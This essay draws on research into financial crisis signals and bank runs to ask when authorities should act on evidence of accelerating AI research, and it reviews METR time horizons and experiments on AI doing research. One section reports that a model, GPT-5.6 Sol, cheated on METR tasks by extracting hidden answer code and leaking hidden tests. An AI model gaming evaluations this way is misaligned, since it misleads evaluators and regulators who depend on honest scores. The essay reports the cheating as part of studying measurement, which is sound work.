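In the five years before a crisis, spreads were unusually low. They were about 20% below normal on a simple average, and 34% below in a regression that allowed for growth in credit and output. Spreads then rose to about 50% above normal in the year after the crisis began. Krishnamurthy and Muir take the jump as a sign that crises surprise investors. Low spreads would have been worse than no signal for a government that treated them as reassurance, because it would have felt safest shortly before the crisis.

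Once the spread jumped, the size of the jump was informative. Among the crises, a rise one standard deviation larger was associated with output about 7% lower three years later. But the data are annual, so they can't show whether an official gets a day's warning or a month's. The crises are also dated from the peak of economic activity, which usually comes some time before banks fail or depositors run.

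Spreads have also jumped without a disaster following. Krishnamurthy and Muir give two American examples, the failures of the railway company Penn Central in 1970 and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, neither of which did measurable damage to the economy. They suggest that a jump is dangerous mainly when credit has been growing fast and banks are fragile. That seems plausible, but in 1998 the New York Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue the fund and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, and their response may have prevented the harm.

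Low spreads combined with fast credit growth might serve as a warning, and over the full sample the combination predicted crises fairly well. The results were considerably weaker when Krishnamurthy and Muir used only the data available at each date, as a real forecaster would have to. The results also depended on whose list of crises they used. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 keeps the main pattern, in which spreads are low before a crisis and rise sharply when it starts.

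Bank shares were a better early indicator. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, built a record of bank share prices in 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, partly by hand from old newspapers. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 30% in a year, and a panic as a sudden and severe withdrawal of funds from a large part of the banking system. In their monthly data on more than a hundred crises, panics came on average seven months after bank shares had fallen by 30%. Credit spreads reacted much less to the early losses, as one would expect, since shareholders lose money first and lenders lose only once the shareholders' stake is gone.

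The average warning of seven months is long, but it comes only from episodes that turned into crises, so it doesn't show how often a 30% fall in bank shares leads to a panic. Krishnamurthy and Muir provide a rough indication. For the countries and years in their data, the list of crises by Baron and colleagues has 56 entries, and only a little over half are within five years of a crisis on a list based on actual runs and bank closures. Some of the remaining falls may have been stock market noise.

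Many bank share crashes without a panic still signaled real trouble. Baron and colleagues found that such a crash was associated with output 2.9% lower after three years, compared with 3.4% for bank share crashes overall. In Japan in the 1990s and Spain from 1977 to 1982, banks lost heavily but depositors mostly stayed put, because of government guarantees, intervention or supervisors who tolerated weak banks. A government that waited for a run would have missed these crises. Share prices had already fallen, but without a run no one faced a deadline to act.

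Researchers still disagree about which historical episodes were banking crises. Baron and colleagues removed some from earlier lists and added others that historians had forgotten. Officials would likely find it hard to recognise a crisis from prices in its first week, since even experts with decades of hindsight cannot agree on when crises happened.

### Runs and share prices in March 2023

The runs of March 2023 allow a more precise test, because the Federal Reserve operates the system through which banks send each other large payments. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used its confidential records to look for runs at 663 banks that sent at least 30 such payments a day. For each bank $i$ on each day $t$ they calculated

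$$z_{it} = \frac{n_{it} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $n_{it}$ is the money received minus the money sent, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of that figure over the previous year. They counted a run when the score fell below −5, meaning an outflow five standard deviations worse than the bank's average. They left out banks that had crossed this line earlier for ordinary reasons.

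By this measure, 22 banks suffered a run between 9 and 14 March, while only two banks failed. Five had a run on Friday 10 March and 19 on Monday 13 March, some on both days. The Monday runs came after the government had promised to protect depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, but not those at other banks. Small depositors hardly took part. On the day of a run, the typical affected bank sent out about three times as much money as usual but made only about 20% more payments.

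Share prices were a poor guide to which banks had runs. Cipriani and colleagues report that 30 banks lost more than 20% of their share value and that nine of them had a run. The table below combines these figures with their other totals, assuming that all 30 are among the 238 listed banks in their comparison.

| Type of bank | Banks | Runs | Share with a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, shares fell by more than 20% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
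| Listed, smaller fall or none | 208 | 9 | 4% |
| Not listed | 386 | 4 | 1% |

A run was about seven times as likely at a bank whose share price had a large fall as at other listed banks, so share prices were informative. But 21 of the 30 large falls occurred at banks that had no run, and 13 of the 22 runs happened at banks with a smaller fall or no share price. Share prices were also of little use for forecasting runs, because returns and outflows were related only on the days of the runs.

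Balance sheets gave some warning. On average, the banks that suffered runs had less cash, less capital and more uninsured deposits. The fullest statistical model estimated their chance of a run at 10.9%, against 3.3% for the rest. That difference is useful for deciding which banks to examine, but a supervisor who acted on it would have been wrong about most of them. Among the banks without a run, 37 were in the weakest tenth on at least two of four main measures.

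The payments data appear to give a clear signal, unlike share prices, but Cipriani and colleagues chose their threshold after seeing how outflows behaved in March. In the year before, fewer than 0.2% of daily scores fell below −5, but with 663 banks that could still mean about one alert every working day, nearly all of them false. A supervisor watching in real time would have needed a way to tell the first real run from these false alerts, although 19 alerts on one Monday would have been hard to dismiss.

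Some private firms probably did see the runs as they happened. Much of the money went to the largest banks, which could tell where it was coming from. On the Monday, those banks cut their payments to the affected banks by about 30%, while their payments to other banks stayed the same. Public information may also have helped start the runs. Friday's outflows came mostly after the announcement that Silicon Valley Bank had failed, and listed banks were much more likely to suffer a run than unlisted banks with similar balance sheets. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that public signals helped depositors coordinate.

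Most of the affected banks survived by borrowing instead of selling securities at a loss. They borrowed first from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and in some cases from the Federal Reserve. On average, the survivors had recovered their deposits relative to other banks by the end of June, but they had to pay noticeably higher interest to do so. In their June 2026 revision of the paper, Cipriani and colleagues still count 22 runs and two failures, and add that some of the withdrawn money left the banking system altogether.

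*Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) analyses 160,000 tweets about Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and a group of banks that had no runs. Sentiment about the two failed banks worsened before their runs, though the change was easy to see only for Silicon Valley Bank. Two failures are far too few to estimate how often such a measure would be wrong.

### Runs that did not end in failure

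A run is a much stronger sign of distress than a falling share price, but new evidence from a period with little government support suggests that even a run often does not mean that the bank is failing. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old American newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. When they checked the results against four samples of known events, about 95% matched.

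A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from a base of less than 1%. Even so, more runs ended with the bank surviving than failing. The outcome depended heavily on the bank's condition beforehand. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did. Newspapers blamed a false rumour or a misunderstanding for 53 of the runs. Only 11% of these ended in failure, mostly at banks that turned out to be weak or fraudulent.

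Other local news helped to distinguish the runs that ended in failure from those that did not, though the queues outside would have looked much the same. A run that followed runs on other local banks was less likely to end in failure, probably because nervous depositors were withdrawing from sound banks too. Failure was more likely when a run followed a rise in local business failures, because the bank's own borrowers had stopped paying. Surviving banks often took in new money from their owners or borrowed from other banks, and 28% of them stopped paying out for a time, often while examiners checked whether they were solvent.

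These results weaken the theory that panic alone regularly destroys healthy banks. However, newspapers may have missed small runs that ended quietly, and modern depositors can move money faster than a local bank can find an investor. Correia and colleagues point out that an insolvent bank can keep paying its depositors for some time, so a run may still determine when it fails. For officials in 1933 or 2023, a run was therefore better evidence of how much time they had to act than of whether the bank deserved to be saved.

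## Theory: how the quality of a signal changes the time to act

### Why a run forces a decision

Banks pay depositors in the order they arrive, so a run leaves officials little time. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built the standard model of a run around this rule. In the model, a bank invests deposits in a project that pays off after two periods. After one period, each depositor learns whether they need their money now or can wait, and nobody else can check. The bank pays a fixed sum to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait.

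Suppose 100 people deposit 1 each. The project returns 1.5 per 1 invested if it runs to completion, but only 1 if the bank stops it early. The bank promises 1.2 to anyone who withdraws early, and 25 depositors need their money then. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 30, the remaining 70 grows to 105, and each of the 75 who waited gets 1.4. Waiting pays better than withdrawing as long as fewer than 50 people withdraw. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 83 of them, and the other 17 get nothing.

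Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no depositor could do better by changing only their own decision. Diamond and Dybvig note that a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots could set off the run, if all depositors see it and expect one another to react.

The model explains why officials face a deadline in a run, although it does not measure time in hours or days and so cannot show how fast the run will go. Each early payment uses up money that later depositors would have received, and the bank cannot take the payment back. Officials have until the bank next opens to change what depositors expect.

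An announcement may be enough to do that. If the bank commits to stop paying after 40 withdrawals, people who can wait know they will get at least 1.3, so they have no reason to queue. A government guarantee also works, and the government never has to pay out if depositors believe the guarantee and the normal level of withdrawals is known. But Diamond and Dybvig point out that a run can start merely because depositors expect the central bank to be unwilling to lend, so officials who hesitate can make a run worse.

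Little of this applies to AI research. Competition between AI developers is slightly similar, because each may hurry if it expects the others to hurry, but it sets no deadline for officials to act. The model extends to any firm that funds long projects with very short-term loans, so lenders could run on a heavily indebted AI developer. But they would do so because they feared not being repaid, which might well happen when the developer's research was slowing down.

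### Acting on a probability

Without a deadline, officials have to decide how sure they need to be before they act. A simple rule is to act when the expected benefit is greater than the cost,

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of danger, $C$ is the cost of acting and $L$ is the loss that acting would avert if the danger is real. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, assume that officials follow essentially this rule. If a pause in AI training would cost 50 and avert a loss of 100, officials should order it once the probability of danger is above 50%. If it would cost only 10, they should order it above 10%. A remedy that works only half the time averts half as much, which doubles the threshold.

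New evidence changes $p$ through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, the chance of danger divided by the chance of no danger:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{signal if danger})}{P(\text{signal if no danger})}$$

The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the signal. An official who starts with a 5% probability of danger has odds of 1 to 19. One signal that is 100 times more likely if there is danger raises those odds to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%. The official's estimate is then above both thresholds on the day the signal arrives.

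Now suppose the evidence comes in quarterly reports, and an alarming report is only twice as likely if there is danger as if there is none. If every report is alarming and the reports are independent, the probability of danger rises to 9.5% after one report, 17% after two, 30% after three, 46% after four and 63% after five. The official's estimate passes 10% after 6 months but passes 50% only after 15 months.

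Financial signals vary widely in strength. Newspaper records of American bank runs between 1863 and 1934 imply that a run had a likelihood ratio of roughly 60 or more as a sign that the bank would fail that year. In March 2023, a fall of more than 20% in a listed bank's share price had a ratio of only about 5 as a sign that the bank was suffering a run. No one can calculate such a ratio for reports on AI research, because there has been no confirmed case of dangerous acceleration. The ratio of 2 is only an illustration, and officials who assumed different ratios would draw different conclusions from the same report.

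The 15 months is also a best case. Suppose a report is alarming 60% of the time when there is danger and 30% of the time when there is none. An alarming report then doubles the odds of danger, but 40% of reports are reassuring even when the danger is real, and each of those cuts the odds by about 43%. If the danger is real, an official would need on average about four or five years of quarterly reports for the estimated probability of danger to pass 50%, and one to two years for it to pass 10%.

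A lower threshold therefore removes much of the delay but causes more false alarms. If the official's probabilities are accurate, acting at 17% means acting unnecessarily about five times in six, compared with a little more than one time in three at 63%. When there is no danger, the chance that the reports ever push the probability past 50% is at most about 5%, however long they continue. The chance that they ever push it past 10% could be as high as 47%.

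This arithmetic applies to AI as well as to banks. It suggests that an authority should have some mild measures it can take on weak evidence, because wrongly sending in inspectors does far less damage than wrongly stopping a company's research. The authority could send inspectors when it thinks an emergency is 10% likely and order a pause only at 50%.

### Reports that share a mistake

The calculation so far treats each report as independent evidence, but successive reports on AI research may use the same company's data, the same tasks and the same method. If the method is flawed, the flaw will probably affect every report that uses it.

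Suppose there is a 5% chance that the method is stuck and produces an alarming report every quarter, whether or not there is danger. Otherwise the reports behave as before. The table shows the probability of danger after an unbroken series of alarming reports.

| Alarming reports in a row | Months | Independent reports | 5% chance of a stuck method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 9.5% | 8.9% |
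| 2 | 6 | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 9 | 30% | 15% |
| 4 | 12 | 46% | 14% |
| 5 | 15 | 63% | 11% |

If the method might be stuck, the probability of danger peaks at 15% and then falls. Even in real danger, a working method would rarely give four or five alarming reports in a row, so a long series begins to look like a fault. An official with a threshold of 50% would never act on an unbroken series of alarming reports, but one with a threshold of 10% would still act after 6 months. A low threshold therefore has a further advantage when reports might share a mistake.

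A different kind of evidence would help more than another report in the same series. After three reports, the probability of danger is 15%. An alarming report from another organisation with its own data and method would raise that to 26%, if such a report were also twice as likely when there is danger as when there is not. A fourth alarming report from the original series would lower the 15% slightly. The example is extreme, because real flaws usually bias a measure without completely determining its result, but a milder shared error would also make each further report worth less than the one before.

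### The value of waiting

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting. Officials can often act later, and whether they should depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose that the probability of danger is 30%, that acting would cause a loss of 10 but avert a loss of 100 if the danger is real, and that a report will settle the question in three months.

Suppose officials see a 30% chance of danger and would have to spend 10 to act. If the danger is that a bank will fail in the morning, help in three months would be useless and the failure would cause a loss of 100. Waiting has an expected loss of 30% of 100, or 30, so officials should spend the 10 tonight. If the danger comes from AI research and a three-month delay would add only 5 to the eventual 10, waiting has an expected loss of 30% of 15, or 4.5, which is less than 10. The officials should rescue the bank at once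 but wait before restricting AI research, even though they are equally sure of the danger in both cases.

The harm from acting late in an AI emergency is much harder to estimate than the harm from letting a bank open without cash. It could also rise steeply from one quarter to the next during an intelligence explosion, so an authority that relied on last quarter's estimate would wait too long.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the next report could change the decision. Suppose an official would act at a probability of 10% and already estimates it at 30%. One reassuring report of the weak kind described above would lower that estimate to only about 20%, and the official would still act. Weak evidence is therefore a good reason to delay while the probability is below the threshold, but a poor one once the probability is well above it.

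People may wait for better information even when it isn't worth the delay. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) describes laboratory markets in which students played bank regulators. When the students could pay to delay a decision and get better information, they often did, because they wanted to avoid being wrong, and the group was worse off overall. Real officials have far more experience than students, but they also have more to lose from a public mistake.

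### Prices that already include the rescue

Even a precise price can become hard to interpret once traders expect officials to act on it. In the model by Bond and colleagues, traders know exactly what a firm is worth but officials do not. Suppose officials would add 20 to the value of any firm worth less than 100. A firm worth 90 trades at 110, because traders expect the help. A firm worth 110 gets no help and also trades at 110. Officials who see only the price cannot tell which firm needs help, and the same problem affects every price between 100 and 120.

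Officials also cannot solve the problem by treating the two firms alike. If they helped every firm that traded at 110, the sound firm would be worth 130 and would no longer trade at 110. If they helped neither, the weak firm would trade at 90, and officials would see that it needed help. No price is consistent with both what traders expect and what officials would do. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in which dealers stop trading the shares to avoid losing money.

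Officials can avoid this if they have fairly good information of their own. In the example, their estimate has to be within 10 of the firm's true value, which is half of what their help adds. They would then estimate the weak firm at between 80 and 100 and the sound one at between 100 and 120, so they could identify each firm by using the estimate and the price together. If their estimate is only just good enough, they may still help some sound firms by mistake. Officials can therefore use prices to add to what inspectors know, but not to replace inspectors. There is some evidence of the effect in real markets. For example, Bond and colleagues cite a study in which the price of weaker banks' debt rose after an unexpectedly poor examination rating.

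One remedy is to let people trade a contract that pays 1 if officials intervene. It would trade at 1 for the weak firm and at 0 for the sound one, so the two prices together would show which firm was which. In the model, this works however little officials know. Davis and Prescott (2015), in *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion*, found that such a contract reduced mistaken decisions in laboratory markets but was far from eliminating them.

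Expected intervention could also hide acceleration in an AI developer's share price. A pause in training would probably cost a developer money, and Bond and colleagues find that prices stay informative when intervention makes a weak firm less valuable, because the firm then trades lower still. But that result assumes that the firms that need intervention are the least valuable. Officials would want to restrain the AI developers whose research was moving fastest, and investors might value those developers most highly. If officials were expected to impose a pause that cut 20 from the value of any developer worth more than 100, developers otherwise worth 90 and 110 would both trade at 90, and officials could not tell from the price which one was accelerating. This effect is probably small while investors doubt that any government would act, but it would grow as emergency powers became more credible.

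Traders may also stop looking for the information. In an early draft of *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue that speculators may have less incentive to trade on what they know if the government will use the price to decide whether to intervene.

### Fixed triggers with two prices or none

An authority could instead commit to act whenever a price crosses a fixed threshold. The best-studied example is contingent capital, a bank bond that turns into shares when a trigger is reached, so that a weak bank owes less without finding new investors. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, studied bonds with a market price as the trigger and concluded that there may be several consistent prices, or none, unless traders expect the conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and bondholders.

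In Davis and Prescott's example, a bond converts if the share price falls below $5, and conversion changes the value of a share by $2. Suppose first that conversion takes $2 from shareholders and that a share would otherwise be worth $6. If traders expect no conversion, they pay $6 and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, they pay $4 and it does, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. Now suppose that conversion adds $2 and that a share would otherwise be worth $3.50. At a price of $3.50 the bond would convert, making the share worth $5.50, but at $5.50 it would not convert, so no price matches the value of the share that would result.

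In *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in Sundaresan and Wang's main theorem. They showed that if trading is continuous and the bank's value moves randomly, there can be a single consistent price even when conversion penalises shareholders. Several prices remain possible in simpler models where all trading happens at once, like the $6 example.

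Every contingent bond issued by 2018 used an accounting trigger instead of a market price, so the evidence on price triggers comes from the laboratory. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market‐Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2014) reported the first of two experiments, with 424 volunteers; the second had 234. Traders had 110 seconds to buy and sell an asset. Conversion then depended on the median price, either through a fixed trigger or through a student regulator's decision. According to the Cleveland Fed's summary, both methods worked well when the asset's value was far from the trigger, but mistakes were common close to it. Regulators generally led to fewer mistakes than the fixed trigger when conversion lowered the asset's value, and more when conversion raised it.

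Restraining a highly valued AI developer would lower its share price towards those of firms that need no intervention, just as a conversion that helps a weak bank raises its share price towards those of healthy banks. If the laboratory results carry over, intervening automatically at a fixed share price would therefore lead to fewer mistakes than leaving the decision to an official who watches the share price.

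A government would probably base an AI trigger on the measured acceleration factor, which covers research already done. Unlike a share price, that measure would not automatically reflect what people expect the government to do next. But a developer that expected restrictions at a factor of two would have a reason to report 1.9, as some banks understated their borrowing costs for Libor.

Measures of past results can also be late. Since 1992, American regulators have had to restrict banks as their accounting capital falls. Yet the Cleveland Fed reports that commercial banks that failed in the 2008 crisis still had positive capital on paper, on average, when regulators closed them, and that losses on these banks averaged around 25% of their assets. An AI trigger based on completed research could have the same weakness.

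### What everyone knows that everyone knows

Several authorities often have to act together, so it matters who else has seen a signal. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A number on a public screen is close to common knowledge, while a confidential report sent separately to each authority is not.

Suppose two governments are considering restrictions on AI training. Each gains 1 if both act and loses 4 if it acts alone, because its companies fall behind. Each should then act only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. An auditor privately convinces both that the danger is real, but each thinks there is only a 75% chance that the other has been briefed, so neither acts. If the auditor publishes the finding, each knows that the other has seen it, and they can act together. They still might not, because each will hold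 back if it expects the other to.

Publishing a bank's outflow can therefore speed up both the rescue and the run. AI research has no depositors who could run on the news, so publication is safer in that respect.

More public information can also do harm. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied people who want to respond correctly to events but also want to match what others do. If they have no useful information of their own, more public information always helps them. If they do have some, it can make them worse off, because they may follow a poor public number that others are watching and neglect better private evidence. A widely quoted but inaccurate index of AI research speed could have this effect on governments with their own inspectors.

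Officials can also create common knowledge without publication. In 2008, American officials could telephone one another or meet in one room, so they did not need a screen to know what their colleagues knew. An AI auditor could brief several governments in the same meeting, where each would see the others receive the evidence, without publishing details that might help rival developers. Those governments would then have common knowledge, but legislators and voters outside the room would still have to take their word for the danger.

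## Tests and experiments on how well AI does AI research

People outside the AI companies learn about AI research automation largely from public tests. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Most of the tasks behind the chart are software tasks that a computer can grade, and only a few recent experiments have tested AI on the less tidy parts of research.

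### How METR builds a time horizon

METR begins by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, used two collections of tasks called HCAST and RE-Bench, plus 66 shorter ones. METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks, about eight times on each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

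$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $k$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when $t$ equals $h$. A horizon of 10 hours therefore means that the model succeeds half the time on work that would take a person 10 hours. The model itself may need only minutes.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve shows the model succeeding 80% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put it at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and the curve implies a 90% horizon of 47 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. The 99% horizon would be nearly impossible to check, because if even 2% of the tasks were scored incorrectly,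 no model could succeed 99% of the time.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. It matters less in AI research when failed attempts are easy to spot and discard. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, but a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason.

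Another critic, Witkin, argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as a typical expert on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time, which most readers of the chart care about, would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. That is a real possibility, since it is expensive to find several experts willing to spend days or weeks on the same problem.

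Witkin's complaint about realism is harder to answer. METR's tasks were scored automatically, involved no other agents and seldom penalized a mistake, and the 2025 paper found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam calculates that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found on its own internal work and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would again leave the trend intact, but Naam finds that the gap with OpenAI's figures widened between June and October. The companies' tasks and definitions of success differ from METR's, which may explain part of the gap.

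### Running out of hard tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model usually completes and others that it usually fails. By early 2026, the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, had a horizon of 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

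At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, going from the 5-hour bottom of that interval to its 66-hour top would take about 15 months, so the chart could not place the best public model within a year of progress. The model's estimate was also twice that of one released only two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The chart was least precise at the top of its range, where an official watching for an intelligence explosion would most need precision.

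Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less (METR 2026). A 20% cut equals only about six weeks of progress, but the correction also made the trend less steep because it affected recent models most. In January, METR had revised its tasks and re-estimated 14 models, finding a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (METR 2026). That is much slower than the recent doubling time of four months, so a forecast based on the chart also depends on the starting date.

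METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Marcus replies that the chart had reached this limit only at 50% success and still had plenty of room at 80%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, it reaches 16 hours a little over two doublings later, so switching to it would keep the chart usable for about nine more months.

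### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any public model in the same test setup. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR (2026) reported three estimates.

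| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

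METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. If an authority had promised to act when a model passed 40 hours, the same runs would have given it one estimate below that threshold and two above it. METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This was probably reasonable, but relying on the trend makes it harder to detect a break from it.

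### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

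The new tasks let METR measure horizons beyond its old limit of 16 hours, but it will have to keep adding longer ones. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a horizon of one working week becomes ten weeks. Timing a person on a task that long would take ten weeks of work. METR can estimate the time instead, but the horizon then depends on someone's opinion of how hard the task is.

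The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is AI research, and METR does it professionally, so the models' failure to design useful ones is more relevant to AI research automation than another solved programming problem would be. But that result rests on the opinion of METR's staff, who may have exacting or unusual standards.

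A likely reason for the difference is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. Choosing a promising research direction is much harder to reward, because people may not know for months whether the choice was good.

### Experiments on real work

Unlike a benchmark, which measures what a model can do alone, a randomised trial can measure how much AI helps a person. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. With AI, they took 19% longer. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* gives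 the same figure.

The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. When METR repeated the experiment, developers who had taken part before were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR said in February 2026 that these figures were unreliable and probably too low, because many developers had refused to join or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. As the tools became more useful, fewer developers were willing to work without them, which weakened the experiment's comparison group.

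The trial's finding that participants misjudged how AI affected their speed has held up better than its finding that AI slowed them down. AI companies often ask their own staff how much faster AI makes them, and the trial shows that competent people can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. It does not show that people always overestimate the speedup, and nobody has run a comparable trial inside a leading AI company.

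Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on whole research questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps alone. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not find the answers online or in their training data. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

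The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. This is the most direct public evidence on whether AI can do AI research from start to finish, but it covers only two papers. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time. The graders also knew their own answers and may have been slow to recognise a good result of a different kind. That seems unlikely to explain the whole failure, since they accepted that the engineering was complete.

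A narrower METR test gave AI a research goal that a computer can score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, a sum that by its estimate would pay for enough human work to gain about 4%. The models made only small gains. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, partly because contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The test still complements the work of Kirgis and colleagues, because its scoring doesn't depend on a subjective grader.

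### How each camp explains better coding

These results are reasonably consistent. AI has become very good at the programming part of AI research but is still weak at choosing what to do and judging whether it worked. People who accept this still disagree about what comes next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's report on its workshop, traces much of the disagreement to different models of how automation proceeds. The table applies each model to the same observation, that AI is getting better at coding.

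| Model | Expected course | What better coding means |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding growth | AI takes over more and more of the work, and research becomes 10, 100, then 1,000 times as productive | The first stage of an explosion |
| Early plateau | AI takes over more of the work, but each advance needs more research than the last | More output, with less and less to show for it |
| Bottlenecks | AI automates some activities and people still have to do the rest | Progress towards a fixed ceiling |
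| New human tasks | Automation keeps creating work that AI cannot yet do | Faster research, with people still at the centre |

The bottleneck model is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time. If AI makes coding ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding becomes instantaneous, the factor is only 2. The doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic could therefore be close to a ceiling or an early point on a rising curve, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

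Evidence that seems to support the view that progress will be slow is just as easy to reinterpret. In 2025 AI models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Toner and colleagues describe how one person could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while another could blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement once someone fixed them. The rejected NeurIPS results can be interpreted in the same two ways. People who expect a plateau can also cite Epoch AI, which found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics but warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

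Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic persuaded some experts who had thought such a speedup was further off. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who is named on CSET's report, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate was well above that range. But it mostly showed how fast research is moving now, so experts can still disagree, as they did before, about whether it will level off.

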